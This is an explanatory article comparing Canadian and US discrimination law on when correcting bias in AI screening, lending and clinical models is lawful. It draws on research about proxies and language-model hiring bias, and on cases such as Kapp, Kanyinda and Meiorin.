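# When Correcting Bias in AI Outputs Is Lawful and When It Is Discrimination: Canadian and United States Law Compared

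## What is a corrective intervention, and why might correcting bias be discrimination?

Employers, lenders, hospitals and public agencies use machine-learning models to help decide whom to interview, which loans to approve and which patients to screen. These models find patterns in past records and apply them to new people. Their results often differ between men and women, or between racial groups, in ways nobody intended. A corrective intervention is any deliberate change to a model, its data or its outputs that aims to reduce a disadvantage for a protected group. Members of a protected group share a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability. The law restricts treating people differently based on these characteristics.

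Deleting race or sex from a model's inputs rarely removes the bias, because other inputs stand in for the missing trait. To find and reduce the bias, a developer usually has to know who belongs to which group, but discrimination law exists largely to keep decision-makers from acting on that knowledge. In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, the legal scholar Pauline Kim asks whether a designer who considers race to protect Black people has thereby discriminated against white people. Canada's constitution provides that programs for improving the conditions of disadvantaged groups are not discrimination, whereas US law presumes racial classifications unlawful whatever their purpose. US law has grown stricter since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (SFFA).

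### Why blinding a model fails

An input that stands in for a protected trait is a proxy. The usual American example is the zip code, which carries information about race because many neighbourhoods are racially segregated. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, gives surnames and occupations as further examples.

How much the remaining inputs reveal about the protected trait varies widely between datasets. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to predict the trait from everything else in a dataset, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.93 for sex in a standard dataset for predicting income, 0.998 for sex in chest X-rays, and 0.69 for ethnicity in a dataset about reoffending.

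They then tested how a blind model would respond to biased labels. In the income data, they relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners and trained a model that never saw anyone's sex. With the original labels, the model had recognised high earners 8 percentage points more often among men than among women. With the false labels, the gap was 21 points. The same relabelling in the reoffending data, where the proxies were weaker, made no significant difference. So hiding a protected trait from a model offers some protection against biased labels when proxies are weak, but very little when they are strong.

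Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 large language models on nameless résumés written for jobs in Singapore. They produced 4,000 versions that differed only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies listed at the end. The models could infer ethnicity and gender from this free text almost without error, and ethnicity from the languages alone. Résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men tended to rank highest and those with markers of Malay and Indian women lowest, even though the qualifications were identical. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped markers, so the experiment measures how much such cues can influence a model but provides little evidence of how often real applicants lose out.

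Blinding sometimes works. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of Japanese résumés, found a bias in favour of women that nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the candidate's name. Telling the models to disregard name and gender did not eliminate the bias. Presumably the name was the main clue to gender in those résumés. Where clues are scattered through a document, a developer would have to delete much of it, including some useful information. Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, reports that lenders typically drop the inputs they identify as proxies and accept less accurate predictions as a result. For instance, the length of a person's credit history can help predict repayment, but it can also reveal age.

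Leaving race out of a model can sometimes cause bias. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied the prediction of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. A recorded family history of the disease was associated with 1.74 times the odds of cancer among White participants, but with no difference among Black participants. The likely explanation is that clinics record family history less reliably for Black patients, so a blank field is weaker evidence that they have none. A model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. Adding race corrected this and raised the Black share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%, though the overall gain in accuracy was small. But the correction requires knowing each patient's race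 at the time of scoring, which is the use of race that a court is most likely to question.

Even a developer who is satisfied with a model that ignores group membership needs group data to check how it performs. Lenders often lack this data and estimate group membership from surnames and addresses, so the correction is based on guesses about the trait the model is supposed to ignore.

### Where a developer can step in

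Building a model involves a long series of choices, and bias can enter, or leave, at most of them.

A developer can intervene earliest in the data, by collecting more records from a group with few of them or removing an input that is unfair to it. Kim's hypothetical example of an unfair input is supervisor ratings that are consistently lower for Black employees than for equally productive colleagues. Adding records is the popular remedy, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests, and it helps little if the records are wrong about the group's members. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the disadvantaged group from the training data, the gap in results barely changed in most of their datasets, whereas false labels widened it sharply in several. When a fifth of the group's favourable labels were falsified, the gap was smaller without the group's data than with it in six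 of eight comparisons, though most of those differences were within the noise.

A developer can also change what the model predicts. Kim's main example is a health-care algorithm studied by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. Its designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need, and measured need by future spending. Black patients consume less care than equally ill white patients, so at any given score the Black patients were sicker, and healthier white patients got the extra help. When the researchers had the model predict chronic conditions instead of cost, it was similarly accurate and the disparity shrank substantially. The new score did not use patients' race.

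A developer can also correct bias during training, either by imposing a fairness constraint (a mathematical condition on the model's results across groups) or by debiasing fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further so that its outputs depend less on group membership or differ less between groups. Many of these methods use group labels during training and withhold them afterwards. Sharma's proposal, for example, uses the labels to find the revealing inputs and learn an adjustment for each, and the finished model then assesses borrowers without the labels. Several vendors of hiring software advertise a similar separation, and Kim thinks they probably do so to signal that they comply with the law.

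After training, the developer must decide what score is good enough. *From Affirmative Action to Affirmative Algorithms*, which Alice Xiang and Daniel Ho wrote for the research organisation Partnership on AI, describes lenders setting different approval thresholds for white and Black applicants to equalise repayment rates, and developers transforming test scores until the difference between men and women disappears. In both cases, the score a person needs depends on their group. Xiang and Ho warned that courts might come to see such methods as "algorithmic affirmative action".

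Output steering, finally, changes what a finished model produces, through instructions, filters or edits to its internal activity, without retraining it. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of the last method. The researchers added a college affiliation to anonymised résumés, using two historically Black institutions (Howard and Morehouse) and two predominantly white ones (Georgetown and Emory). They had used separate data to identify patterns of activity inside the models that were linked to race. When they deleted those patterns, the bias fell significantly.

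Corrections can also overshoot. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models pairs of job applications that were identical except for the name. The one model from 2023 advanced white-sounding names more often than Black-sounding ones, by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model showed either no significant gap or a gap of at most 3.01 points in favour of the Black-sounding names. Gao and colleagues suspect that the reversal came from changes in the training developers use to make models behave well. This is plausible, but it is an inference, because they measured only outputs. The reversal also does not hold for every task. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for matched male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. All five gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by between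 1% and 3%, though part of that gap came from wording, since the male versions also had more "masculine" descriptions.

Overshooting matters a good deal legally. If a screening model rejects a white applicant because of their name, the applicant has an ordinary discrimination complaint and doesn't have to argue about whether correcting bias is ethical.

### The legal terms

US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment, called direct discrimination elsewhere, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Title VII, the main federal employment discrimination statute, forbids an employer to refuse to hire anyone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin" (EEOC, *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*). Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms one group more than others without sufficient justification.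 Under Title VII, the claimant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer does so, the claimant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Such an alternative serves the same legitimate purpose with a smaller disparity.

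Under these rules, an employer that leaves a skewed model alone risks a disparate-impact claim from the group the model disadvantages. But correcting the model by reference to race risks a disparate-treatment claim from the group that had benefited, because the US prohibitions on race and sex discrimination protect majorities and minorities alike.

Computer scientists have borrowed both terms but tend to use them more loosely than courts do. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (Xiang and Raji, 2019) points out that technical papers often speak of disparate treatment whenever a model takes a protected trait as an input, and of disparate impact whenever outcomes differ between groups. In a treatment case, however, a court examines why the decision-maker acted, and in an impact case, a difference in outcomes is only the first step in the argument.

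Kim notes that the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution does not allow disparate-impact claims, which exist only where a statute creates them. Canadian law calls its counterpart adverse-effect discrimination, and the constitution itself covers it, through section 15(1) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Section 15*, a guide to the provision, a claimant must show that a law or government action, on its face or in its impact, draws a distinction on a protected ground, and that the distinction is discriminatory, for instance because it reinforces or worsens a disadvantage. The claimant does not have to prove an intention to discriminate.

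The Supreme Court of Canada applied this in 2026 in *Quebec (Attorney General) v. Kanyinda*. As York University's *Beyond Neutrality* (2026) recounts, a Quebec regulation excluded refugee claimants from subsidised childcare. The regulation applied in the same way to men and women, but the majority found that it discriminated based on sex because, according to the Court's *Case in Brief*, women more often have the main responsibility for children, and their ability to work depends closely on affordable childcare. If a body subject to the Charter used a screening model that applies one formula to every applicant, the model could be found discriminatory for the same kind of reason.

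The doctrine rests on two ideas of equality. Formal equality means treating people the same, while substantive equality depends on whether treatment reinforces or relieves disadvantage. *Bliss* (1979) shows how much the two can differ. The Supreme Court of Canada found no sex discrimination in unemployment-insurance rules that treated pregnant women worse than other claimants, reasoning that this happened "because they are pregnant and not because they are women". The Court later disavowed that statement. In *Andrews* (1989), its first decision on section 15 of the Charter, it rejected formal equality as the Charter's standard. The Library of Parliament notes that Justice McIntyre used *Bliss* in that decision to show how formally equal treatment can produce inequality.

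American debates usually frame this contrast as anticlassification versus antisubordination. Anticlassification is the view that sorting people by race or a similar trait is itself the wrong, whoever benefits. Antisubordination is the view that discrimination law should break down hierarchies between groups, even if that requires unequal treatment. Xiang and Raji observe that blinding a model puts anticlassification into practice, which helps explain why the two disagreements are parallel. A perfectly blind model satisfies an anticlassificationist but may leave a disadvantaged group no better off.

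### Who has to comply

Section 15 of the Charter and the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection both restrict only government actors. Section 15 applies to legislation, policies, programs and the acts of officials. It can also apply to services that others deliver on the government's behalf, though the Supreme Court of Canada has held that universities are not part of government.

Statutes govern private companies. Title VII covers employers with at least fifteen employees, including state and local governments, as well as employment agencies and unions. Other federal statutes deal with lending, housing, contracts and education. In Canada, the Canadian Human Rights Act and its provincial and territorial counterparts bind employers, landlords and service providers. Courts do not simply apply the Charter test to these acts, although they often refer to case law under one when deciding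 cases under the other.

The same correction can be subject to different rules depending on who makes it. A private American firm that adjusts its hiring model has to comply with Title VII, while a city that makes the same adjustment also has to comply with the Constitution. Some uses of AI fall into gaps between the statutes. Xiang and Raji give the example of Facebook's advertising platform, which let advertisers exclude users by "ethnic affinity." The legal actions that followed covered only advertisements for housing, jobs and credit.

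### An example with 200 applicants

In a hypothetical case, an employer has 200 applicants for a job, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. The groups might be men and women or two racial groups. A screening model picks 80 applicants for interviews, 50 from A and 30 from B. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so B's rate is 0.60 times A's. Lenders calculate the same kind of figure, called the adverse impact ratio, when they check for disparate impact.

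Part of this gap comes from an input that mismeasures group B. An applicant from B can get a worse value on it than an applicant from A who would do the job equally well, much as the family-history field gave the cancer model misleading information about Black patients. The rest has other causes, possibly including real differences in experience or training, which may themselves result from earlier discrimination.

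The employer has only 80 interview places, so every place group B gains is one group A loses. A clinic that finds it has underestimated some patients' risk may be able to add appointments, but the employer's correction will deny an interview to someone who would otherwise have had one, and that person can sue.

If an applicant from A loses an interview in this way, a court would first have to decide whether the correction is differential treatment, or whether the employer only repaired a faulty measurement and applied the repaired version to everybody. Kim argues that earlier scholars skipped this question. They assumed that any use of race in correcting a model was discrimination and defended it as affirmative action, which puts a heavy burden of justification on the developer. If the correction is differential treatment, the court would then have to decide whether the employer can justify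 it, and by what standard. An applicant from B whom the faulty input shut out may instead ask whether the law can require the employer to correct the model, when the employer may be unable to do so without considering race or sex.

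## How does Canada's constitution separate ameliorative programs from discrimination?

If the employer with 200 applicants were a Canadian government department, an applicant from B could claim under section 15 of the Charter that the uncorrected model discriminates, and an applicant from A could claim that the corrected model does. Section 15(1) guarantees every individual the equal protection and equal benefit of the law without discrimination. Section 15(2) still allows governments to adopt measures whose object is "the amelioration of conditions of disadvantaged individuals or groups". The department could use section 15(2) to defend the correction, but it would be little help in defending the uncorrected model.

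Section 15(1) lists race, national or ethnic origin, colour, religion, sex, age, and mental or physical disability. Courts can add analogous grounds, meaning characteristics that people cannot change, or could not change without unacceptable harm to their identity. According to the Department of Justice Canada, the Supreme Court has accepted non-citizenship, marital status and sexual orientation, but not occupation or province of residence. In *Dickson v. Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation* (2024), the Court added non-resident status in a self-governing Indigenous community.

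### The two steps of section 15(1)

Under the test outlined earlier, a claimant must first prove a distinction based on a protected ground, then show that it imposes a burden or denies a benefit in a way that reinforces, perpetuates or exacerbates disadvantage. In *Quebec (Attorney General) v. Kanyinda* (2026), the childcare case, Justice Andromache Karakatsanis restated this test for the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada and used older cases to explain it.

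One of them, brought under human rights law rather than the Charter, concerned a forest firefighter in British Columbia. The government dismissed her because she failed a new aerobic test, although she had passed three other fitness tests and had done the job successfully for three years. Between 65% and 70% of male applicants passed the new test on their first attempt, compared with 35% of women. Everyone had to meet the same standard, but it kept out capable women because of their sex. The women's pass rate was roughly half the men's, a slightly wider gap than between A and B in the interview example.

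*Weatherall* (1993) shows that a distinction is not always discriminatory. A male prisoner complained that female guards could frisk and watch male prisoners, while male guards could not do the same to female prisoners. As Karakatsanis describes the decision, the Court found no discrimination because women's violence against men is not comparable to men's violence against women, so searches by the opposite sex affect women differently and often more severely.

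The claimant does not have to find a comparison group that is identical in every other respect, or show that the measure is arbitrary or rests on a stereotype. If the claimant succeeds, the government can still defend the measure under section 1 of the Charter, which allows reasonable limits on rights. The government must show that its objective is pressing, that the measure is rationally connected to that objective and impairs the right as little as possible, and that the benefits are in proportion to the harm.

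Even without section 15(2), if group A has long been advantaged, an applicant from A who loses an interview because of a correction will find it hard to show that the loss reinforces a disadvantage. The claim could still succeed, because the Court has said that claimants need not prove historical discrimination. But section 15(2) allows the government to end the case before a court considers whether the loss reinforces a disadvantage.

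### The fishing licence in *R. v. Kapp*

Until the Supreme Court decided *R. v. Kapp* in 2008, courts used section 15(2) of the Charter mainly to interpret section 15(1). Moreau's (2018) commentary on the case describes that earlier role as a reminder that programs for disadvantaged groups often express equality rather than depart from it. In *Kapp*, the Court gave section 15(2) independent force.

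*R v Kapp* began with a strategy that the federal government introduced in 1992 to promote Aboriginal involvement in commercial fishing, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies. Under one of the strategy's pilot programs, the government issued a communal licence to three Aboriginal bands. For 24 hours on August 19 and 20, 1998, only fishers chosen by the bands could fish for salmon at the mouth of the Fraser River in British Columbia, and they could sell their catch. A group of other commercial fishers, most of them non-Aboriginal, fished during those hours in protest and were charged with fishing at a prohibited time. They argued that the licence discriminated against them because of their race. Watson Hamilton notes in *A Vote for R v Kapp as the Leading Equality Case* that this was the first direct challenge based on race the Supreme Court heard under the Charter's equality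 guarantee.

The trial judge agreed with the fishers and stayed the charges. A higher court reversed that decision and convicted them, and British Columbia's Court of Appeal upheld the convictions. The Supreme Court of Canada dismissed the fishers' appeal in *R. v. Kapp* (2008). Eight of the nine judges relied on section 15(2). The ninth, Justice Bastarache, relied on section 25, which protects Aboriginal rights from the effects of the Charter.

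The majority held that a program that draws a distinction on a protected ground is not discriminatory if the government can show that:

- the program has an ameliorative or remedial purpose, and
- it targets a disadvantaged group identified by a protected ground.

A court considers these requirements after the claimant proves a distinction. If the program meets them, the claim fails, and the court does not ask whether the distinction worsens anyone's disadvantage. If it does not, the government can still argue that the program is not discriminatory under section 15(1), or that section 1 justifies it.

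The Court called the legislative goal "the paramount consideration", partly because section 15(2) refers to a program's "object". It also reasoned that governments need room to try new programs, some of which will fail. A requirement of proven effect would be particularly hard for new programs to meet, since their results can't be measured before they run. Section 15(2) is also meant to let governments combat discrimination actively without fear of challenge under section 15(1).

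Courts do not have to accept the government's account of its purpose. They ask whether the government could rationally conclude that its chosen means would contribute to the goal, which requires a correlation between the program and the group's disadvantage. The Department of Justice Canada says this standard is considerably deferential but lets courts identify programs that only nominally serve the disadvantaged.

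The licence met both requirements. The government wanted to negotiate solutions to Aboriginal claims to fishing rights, create economic opportunities for the bands and help them become self-sufficient. Special fishing privileges were a rational means of achieving these goals. The bands were disadvantaged in income, education and other respects. The fishers could not defeat the program by showing that some band members were well off, because it was enough that the group as a whole was disadvantaged. This matters for corrections to AI systems, which usually adjust results for a whole group without checking which members have suffered from discrimination.

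*Kapp* also limited section 15(2) to programs for a specific disadvantaged group, which excludes broad social legislation such as social assistance. The provision does not cover laws that aim to restrict or punish the group's behaviour. If an ameliorative program is part of a larger scheme, section 15(2) protects only the distinctions that serve the ameliorative purpose and are necessary to it. A department therefore could not rely on one correction in a screening model to defend all of the model's features.

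The licence gave one group a valuable opportunity by closing the river to another, much as a correction to a hiring model would if it moved interview places from A to B. The licence lasted only 24 hours, however, and was meant partly to help resolve claims to fishing rights, an aim few hiring corrections would share. *Kapp* is strong authority that an explicit racial distinction can be lawful, but it does not settle how a court would treat a permanent preference in ordinary hiring.

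### Excluding another disadvantaged group

The fishers in *Kapp* were mostly outside the disadvantaged group. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Alberta (Aboriginal Affairs and Northern Development) v. Cunningham* (2011), the people excluded had a history of disadvantage similar to that of the people the program helped.

The Métis are an Aboriginal people descended from European men and Indian women, with a culture distinct from both. Alberta negotiated with them and gave their communities land and a form of self-government. The claimants belonged to the Métis settlement of Peavine, but lost their membership because they had registered as "status Indians" under the federal Indian Act to get medical benefits. Alberta's Metis Settlements Act barred people who voluntarily registered from belonging to a settlement.

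The Court unanimously upheld the exclusion. Chief Justice McLachlin wrote that section 15(2) lets governments help one group "without being paralyzed by the necessity to assist all". But she added to the *Kapp* test a condition that the distinction itself must serve or advance the object of the program. This prevents a government from attaching an unrelated exclusion to a genuine program.

The program met the condition because its object was to preserve Métis identity, culture and self-government. ABlawg's *Greater Rights for Métis Settlements in Alberta?* (2011) quotes the Court's finding that historic distinctions between Métis and Indian culture supported treating the two groups differently. The Court also found that the program would have been harder to carry out without this different treatment. That some people identify as both Métis and Indian did not change the result.

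It is less clear how strictly courts will apply the condition to ordinary programs. Leaving out a second disadvantaged group may save money, but it rarely advances the purpose of helping the first. The Department of Justice Canada therefore expects courts to apply the condition strictly only to programs that preserve a cultural identity, and to uphold exclusions from other programs unless they are an irrational means of pursuing the program's goal. This reading is plausible, given how much the Court deferred to Alberta, but it is the one most favourable to governments, and the department advises the federal government.

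*Cunningham* also shows that section 15(2) makes the most difference when the claimant belongs to a disadvantaged group that the program excludes. Such a claimant may well be able to show that the exclusion worsens their position, so the government has more need of a provision that ends the case early. Claimants from advantaged groups would often fail at the second step of section 15(1) anyway.

### Claims by the group a program is meant to help

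In two 2018 cases, the Court considered whether section 15(2) also protects a government from claims by the intended beneficiaries of its own program. Both concerned Quebec's pay-equity legislation, which requires employers to correct the underpayment of jobs done mainly by women. In *Alliance*, unions challenged amendments that replaced a continuous duty to maintain pay equity with an audit every five years and limited compensation for inequities arising between audits. In *Centrale*, they challenged a delay in extending pay equity to women whose workplaces had no male-dominated jobs for comparison.

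Quebec argued that section 15(2) protected the legislation because its purpose was to help women. The Court rejected this defence because section 15(2) is meant to protect programs from claims by people they exclude. A government cannot use it to defeat a claim by the group that the legislation is supposed to protect. It also cannot defend itself against a claim by one group of women by pointing to what it has done for another group.

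A law that loses the protection of section 15(2) can still be upheld. The Court struck down the amendments in *Alliance* but upheld the delay in *Centrale*, where a majority found discrimination and most of that majority considered it justified under section 1.

These rulings do not fit perfectly with *Cunningham*. The Peavine claimants were Métis, so they arguably belonged to the group the program was meant to help. The best explanation is probably that the program was designed to support the Métis as a people distinct from Indians, which put people who had registered as Indians outside its target group. If so, a government may be able to defend excluding some members of a disadvantaged group by defining the target group narrowly. Suppose a department adjusts its hiring model to help women, but the adjustment works badly for older women. The older women could say that they were among those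 the program was meant to help, while the department could say that it designed the program for younger women returning to work. *Alliance* and *Centrale* would favour the older women, and *Cunningham* would be the department's best authority.

### Causation and the limits of the duty

When section 15(2) does not apply and the rule is neutral on its face, the case often depends on evidence of the rule's effects. *Fraser v. Canada* (2020) concerned the RCMP, the federal police force, which let members share jobs but did not let job-sharers buy back full-time pension benefits. Most job-sharers were women. The majority found that the pension rule discriminated against these women, even though they had chosen to work part-time, because the unequal division of childcare had limited that choice and the rule left them worse off in retirement.

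*Fraser* identifies two useful kinds of evidence: evidence about the group's circumstances, such as who looks after children, and evidence about the rule's results, such as statistics on who loses benefits. A claimant should ideally offer both, but neither is mandatory. The claimant does not have to explain why the rule has a disproportionate effect or show that it affects every member of the group.

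In *R. v. Sharma* (2022), an Indigenous woman's claim failed at this stage. She argued that Parliament had discriminated against Indigenous offenders by making conditional sentences, which offenders serve in the community instead of in prison, unavailable for certain serious offences. Canadian judges must consider alternatives to prison with particular attention to the circumstances of Indigenous offenders, and Parliament had removed one of those alternatives.

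The dissenting judges thought a disproportionate effect could reasonably be inferred from this. The majority wanted evidence that the law had "created or contributed to" the disproportionate impact, and found that the lower court had identified none. Evidence that a group has suffered historic and systemic disadvantage is not enough on its own.

The majority also confirmed that section 15 imposes no general duty to cure social inequality. Governments can address it step by step, and a law that leaves a group's situation unaffected does not violate the Charter. But once the state provides a benefit, it must do so without discriminating. A department has no constitutional duty to offset every disadvantage that applicants from B bring with them, but it is responsible for its own conduct, including its choice of screening model. B's applicants would have to show only that the model contributed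 to the gap in interviews, not that it was the main cause.

### What changed in 2026

The majority of the Supreme Court of Canada said in *Kanyinda* that *R. v. Sharma* had not made section 15 claims harder to prove, disagreeing with some academics and several interveners. Justice Karakatsanis, who had written the dissent in *R. v. Sharma*, pointed out that the majority in that case had expressly said it was not altering the test. The law need only be one cause of the disproportionate impact, and a court can infer the connection where it is reasonable to do so.

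The formal test is therefore the same, but the majority seems to have applied it more generously. The first judge to hear Kanyinda's claim had dismissed it because there was no way to determine what share of the extra childcare costs fell on women. The Supreme Court relied instead on an expert report that combined existing research, data on refugee claimants and interviews with mothers. Among claimants with a child under six, only women told the researchers that a lack of daycare kept them from working. Justice Suzanne Côté, the only dissenter, objected that the sample was very small and that the report did not give the sex of the respondents in each category. These criticisms of the statistics are reasonable, but the majority did not require statistical evidence. Karakatsanis noted that the state often has information that claimants lack. This would usually be true for people rejected by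 a government screening model, since the department would hold the records.

The judges also disagreed about what it means to perpetuate a disadvantage. Côté argued that Quebec had left the excluded women's position unchanged, and that a tax credit made unsubsidised daycare nearly as affordable. The majority replied that the credit did not remove the burden. In 2020, the average unsubsidised place cost $38.00 a day, compared with $8.35 for a subsidised one. In a separate opinion agreeing with the result, Justice Malcolm Rowe considered the exclusion discriminatory because it widened the gap between men and women.

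Whether the excluded women were disadvantaged depends largely on the baseline. They were no worse off than before the subsidy existed, but they were worse off than parents who received it. The same question would arise if a department replaced human screeners with a model. Applicants from B might do no worse than before and still get fewer interviews than equally able applicants from A. On the majority's approach, the department could not defend the model simply by showing that the old screeners were just as biased.

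Quebec's childcare program had helped many women enter the workforce, but the majority held that an ameliorative program is still subject to review under section 15(1). The majority extended the subsidy to all refugee claimant parents in Quebec rather than striking the program down. St-Hilaire (2026), in *Supreme Court of Canada Rules that Excluding Refugee Claimants from Subsidized Childcare*, observes that the majority left little room for the argument that governments may tackle inequality gradually. She also reports that political debate turned immediately to the notwithstanding clause, which lets a legislature override certain Charter rights, including those in section 15.

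Côté warned that requiring governments to provide every benefit without discrimination could discourage them from trying to reduce inequality. According to York University, she also worried that constitutional review of how governments design social programs would intrude on the legislature's role. But the majority did not require Quebec to include everyone. Quebec lost because it subsidised other people without permanent status, such as temporary workers and some foreign students, and could not explain why refugee claimants had a weaker connection to the province.

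### Does the purpose test protect bad programs?

The main criticism of *Kapp* is that a government can sincerely intend to help a group and still do it badly. If courts look mainly at purpose, they may protect programs that rely on stereotypes, achieve nothing or leave out people who need the same help.

Suppose a public agency sets up a training program for women and steers them towards low-paid clerical work, on the assumption that they prefer it. Men who wanted a place would probably lose under section 15(2), because the program's purpose is ameliorative and women are disadvantaged in the labour market. After *Alliance* and *Centrale*, however, women could challenge the program themselves, and the agency could not use section 15(2) against them. This answers much of the criticism well, because the people most harmed by the stereotype can sue. But they need money and evidence to do so,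 and if men object to the same stereotype, a court may still not consider its effects.

Ineffective programs are harder for the Court to deal with. *Kapp* requires a rational connection between the program and the disadvantage, which excludes measures that could not plausibly help, but it does not require the government to measure results. This is a weakness for corrections to AI systems, because popular remedies sometimes do very little. Experiments by Ceccon and colleagues suggest, for example, that collecting more records from a disadvantaged group may barely narrow the gap. A department could probably defend such a correction as rational when it introduced it, even if the gap never narrowed.

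The Court accepted this drawback so that governments could experiment. That is a good reason to tolerate failure at the start of a program, especially when the results are unknown, but it is weaker once they are known. If repeated tests showed that a correction had overshot and now put the formerly favoured group at a disadvantage, a department would struggle to show that continuing it was a rational way to improve anyone's conditions. A court can examine that question under *Kapp*, but the decision does not specify when governments must check.

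The criticism is strongest for underinclusive programs. Without some deference, a government that wanted to help one group might have to help every group in similar need or do nothing. This justifies letting a government help one group first, but does not explain why it should be free to leave out another without giving a reason. If courts applied *Cunningham* strictly, the government would have to connect each exclusion to the program's purpose. On the Department of Justice's reading, it would usually need to show only that the exclusion was not irrational.

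For a screening model, the strength of the excluded group's claim also depends on what the group challenges. Suppose a department corrects its model for women but not for a similar gap affecting Indigenous men. If these men demanded the same correction, the department could reply that section 15(2) entitled it to begin with women. They would have a better claim if they challenged the model itself and showed that it contributed to their lower selection rate. Section 15(2) protects distinctions that serve the ameliorative purpose, and rejecting Indigenous men at a higher rate does nothing to help women.

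## Who in Canada may correct a biased system, and who must?

Section 15(2) protects only governments, so a private company that corrects its model must rely on a human rights statute for its defence. Which statute applies depends on the company's industry. The Canadian Human Rights Act covers federal departments and federally regulated businesses such as banks and airlines, so it applies to a bank's lending model. Provincial and territorial codes cover most other employers, landlords and shops. A Toronto retailer's hiring model, for example, comes under Ontario's Human Rights Code. A federal department must comply with both the Act and the Charter.

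These statutes allow organisations to run programs for disadvantaged groups but also forbid adverse-effect discrimination. An employer may therefore be allowed to make some corrections and required to make others.

### Special programs

Under section 16 of the Canadian Human Rights Act (1985), it is not discriminatory to carry out a "special program, plan or arrangement" designed to prevent, eliminate or reduce a group's disadvantages that relate to a prohibited ground of discrimination. The program must do this by improving the group's opportunities in areas such as employment, services or housing.

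Unlike section 15(2), section 16 is open to any person, including a private company. It also covers disadvantages that a group is only "likely" to suffer, so a bank could rely on it to correct a lending model before the model has rejected anyone. Section 16 refers to "any group of individuals" with a relevant disadvantage, whereas section 15(2) refers to disadvantaged groups. Read literally, section 16 would protect a company that adjusted its model in favour of white applicants because an earlier correction had overshot. A tribunal might well find it odd to call that a special program, since the company would only be ending its own discrimination.

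Section 16 also helps with the shortage of group data by allowing an organisation to collect information about a prohibited ground if it intends to use the information in a special program. The Ontario Human Rights Commission requires organisations in Ontario to tell participants why they are collecting such data and how they will use it, and to use it only for that program. An Ontario employer that collected applicants' ethnicity to correct one hiring model could not simply reuse the data to train another.

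Section 14 of Ontario's Human Rights Code protects programs designed to relieve hardship or economic disadvantage, or to help disadvantaged people achieve equal opportunity. It also protects programs "likely to contribute to the elimination of the infringement of rights". The Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) has compiled this wording alongside that of other provinces and territories. The last ground suits AI corrections well, because the biased model may be infringing people's rights. But "likely" suggests that a program needs some prospect of success as well as a good purpose. Nunavut's provision is stricter, since it covers only programs that achieve their objective or are likely to. A debiasing method that had repeatedly failed tests would be hard to defend under that wording.

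An organisation in Ontario does not need permission to start a special program. The Ontario Human Rights Commission designates programs as meeting the Human Rights Code's requirements only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *Your guide to special programs and the Human Rights Code*. Under a provision reproduced by the Law Commission of Ontario, a tribunal can also recognise a program that the commission has not designated. So in practice, most programs face legal review only if someone complains.

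Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, describes one such complaint, *Horne v. Public Service Alliance of Canada*. The Alliance, a union, had advertised a grievance and adjudication officer job open only to a "qualified woman". The posting cited the union's analysis of its workforce and of the people available for such jobs. Ontario's human rights tribunal dismissed the complaint because section 14 protected the posting. The posting excluded men entirely, which is a much blunter preference than most corrections to a screening model.

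A program can still lose its protection if it is badly designed. The Ontario Human Rights Commission requires the criteria for taking part to relate only to the program's purpose, and a program may not discriminate on other grounds. If an employer corrected its model's bias against women in a way that lowered the scores of women with disabilities, those women could complain. The Code protects programs from challenges by people who "do not experience the same disadvantage", but these women would experience it.

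Employers that want a regulator's approval in advance can seek it in British Columbia, where an approved program does not contravene the human rights code. Approval typically lasts five years and can be renewed, according to a summary of the provincial rules by Nature Canada, a conservation charity. A developer would have to update a model many times in that period, so an approval tied to one version would soon be of little use.

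At the federal level, the Canadian Human Rights Commission can advise on special programs and has published a guide to developing them, *Levelling the Field* (2021), but section 16 does not let it approve them. The Act provides for formal approval only of plans to adapt services, equipment or operations to the needs of people with disabilities. Approval prevents disability complaints about matters the plan covers, unless the commission withdraws the approval because circumstances have changed. A bank that adapted its lending model for applicants with disabilities might be able to use this procedure, but the Act has no equivalent for corrections based on race or sex.

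### When an employer has to correct a standard

The duty to correct comes mainly from the case of the British Columbia firefighter who lost her job over an aerobic test. Lawyers call the Supreme Court's 1999 decision *Meiorin*, after her surname. Once a claimant has shown that a standard disadvantages a protected group, the employer must show that:

- it adopted the standard for a purpose rationally connected to the job,
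- it honestly believed the standard was necessary for that purpose, and
- the standard is reasonably necessary, which means that the employer cannot accommodate people like the claimant without undue hardship.

The government failed on the third point. The researchers had based the test largely on the performance of their subjects, most of whom were men. They had not examined separately whether women needed the same aerobic capacity to fight fires safely. A model trained on the records of existing staff can fail in the same way, because it learns the traits of past successful employees rather than what the job requires.

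The Court expected employers to look for less discriminatory ways of achieving their purpose and to consider whether everyone had to meet a single standard. The possibilities it named included standards that reflected differences between groups or individuals. Later in 1999, in *Grismer*, the Court applied the same test to services, so lenders have to meet it too.

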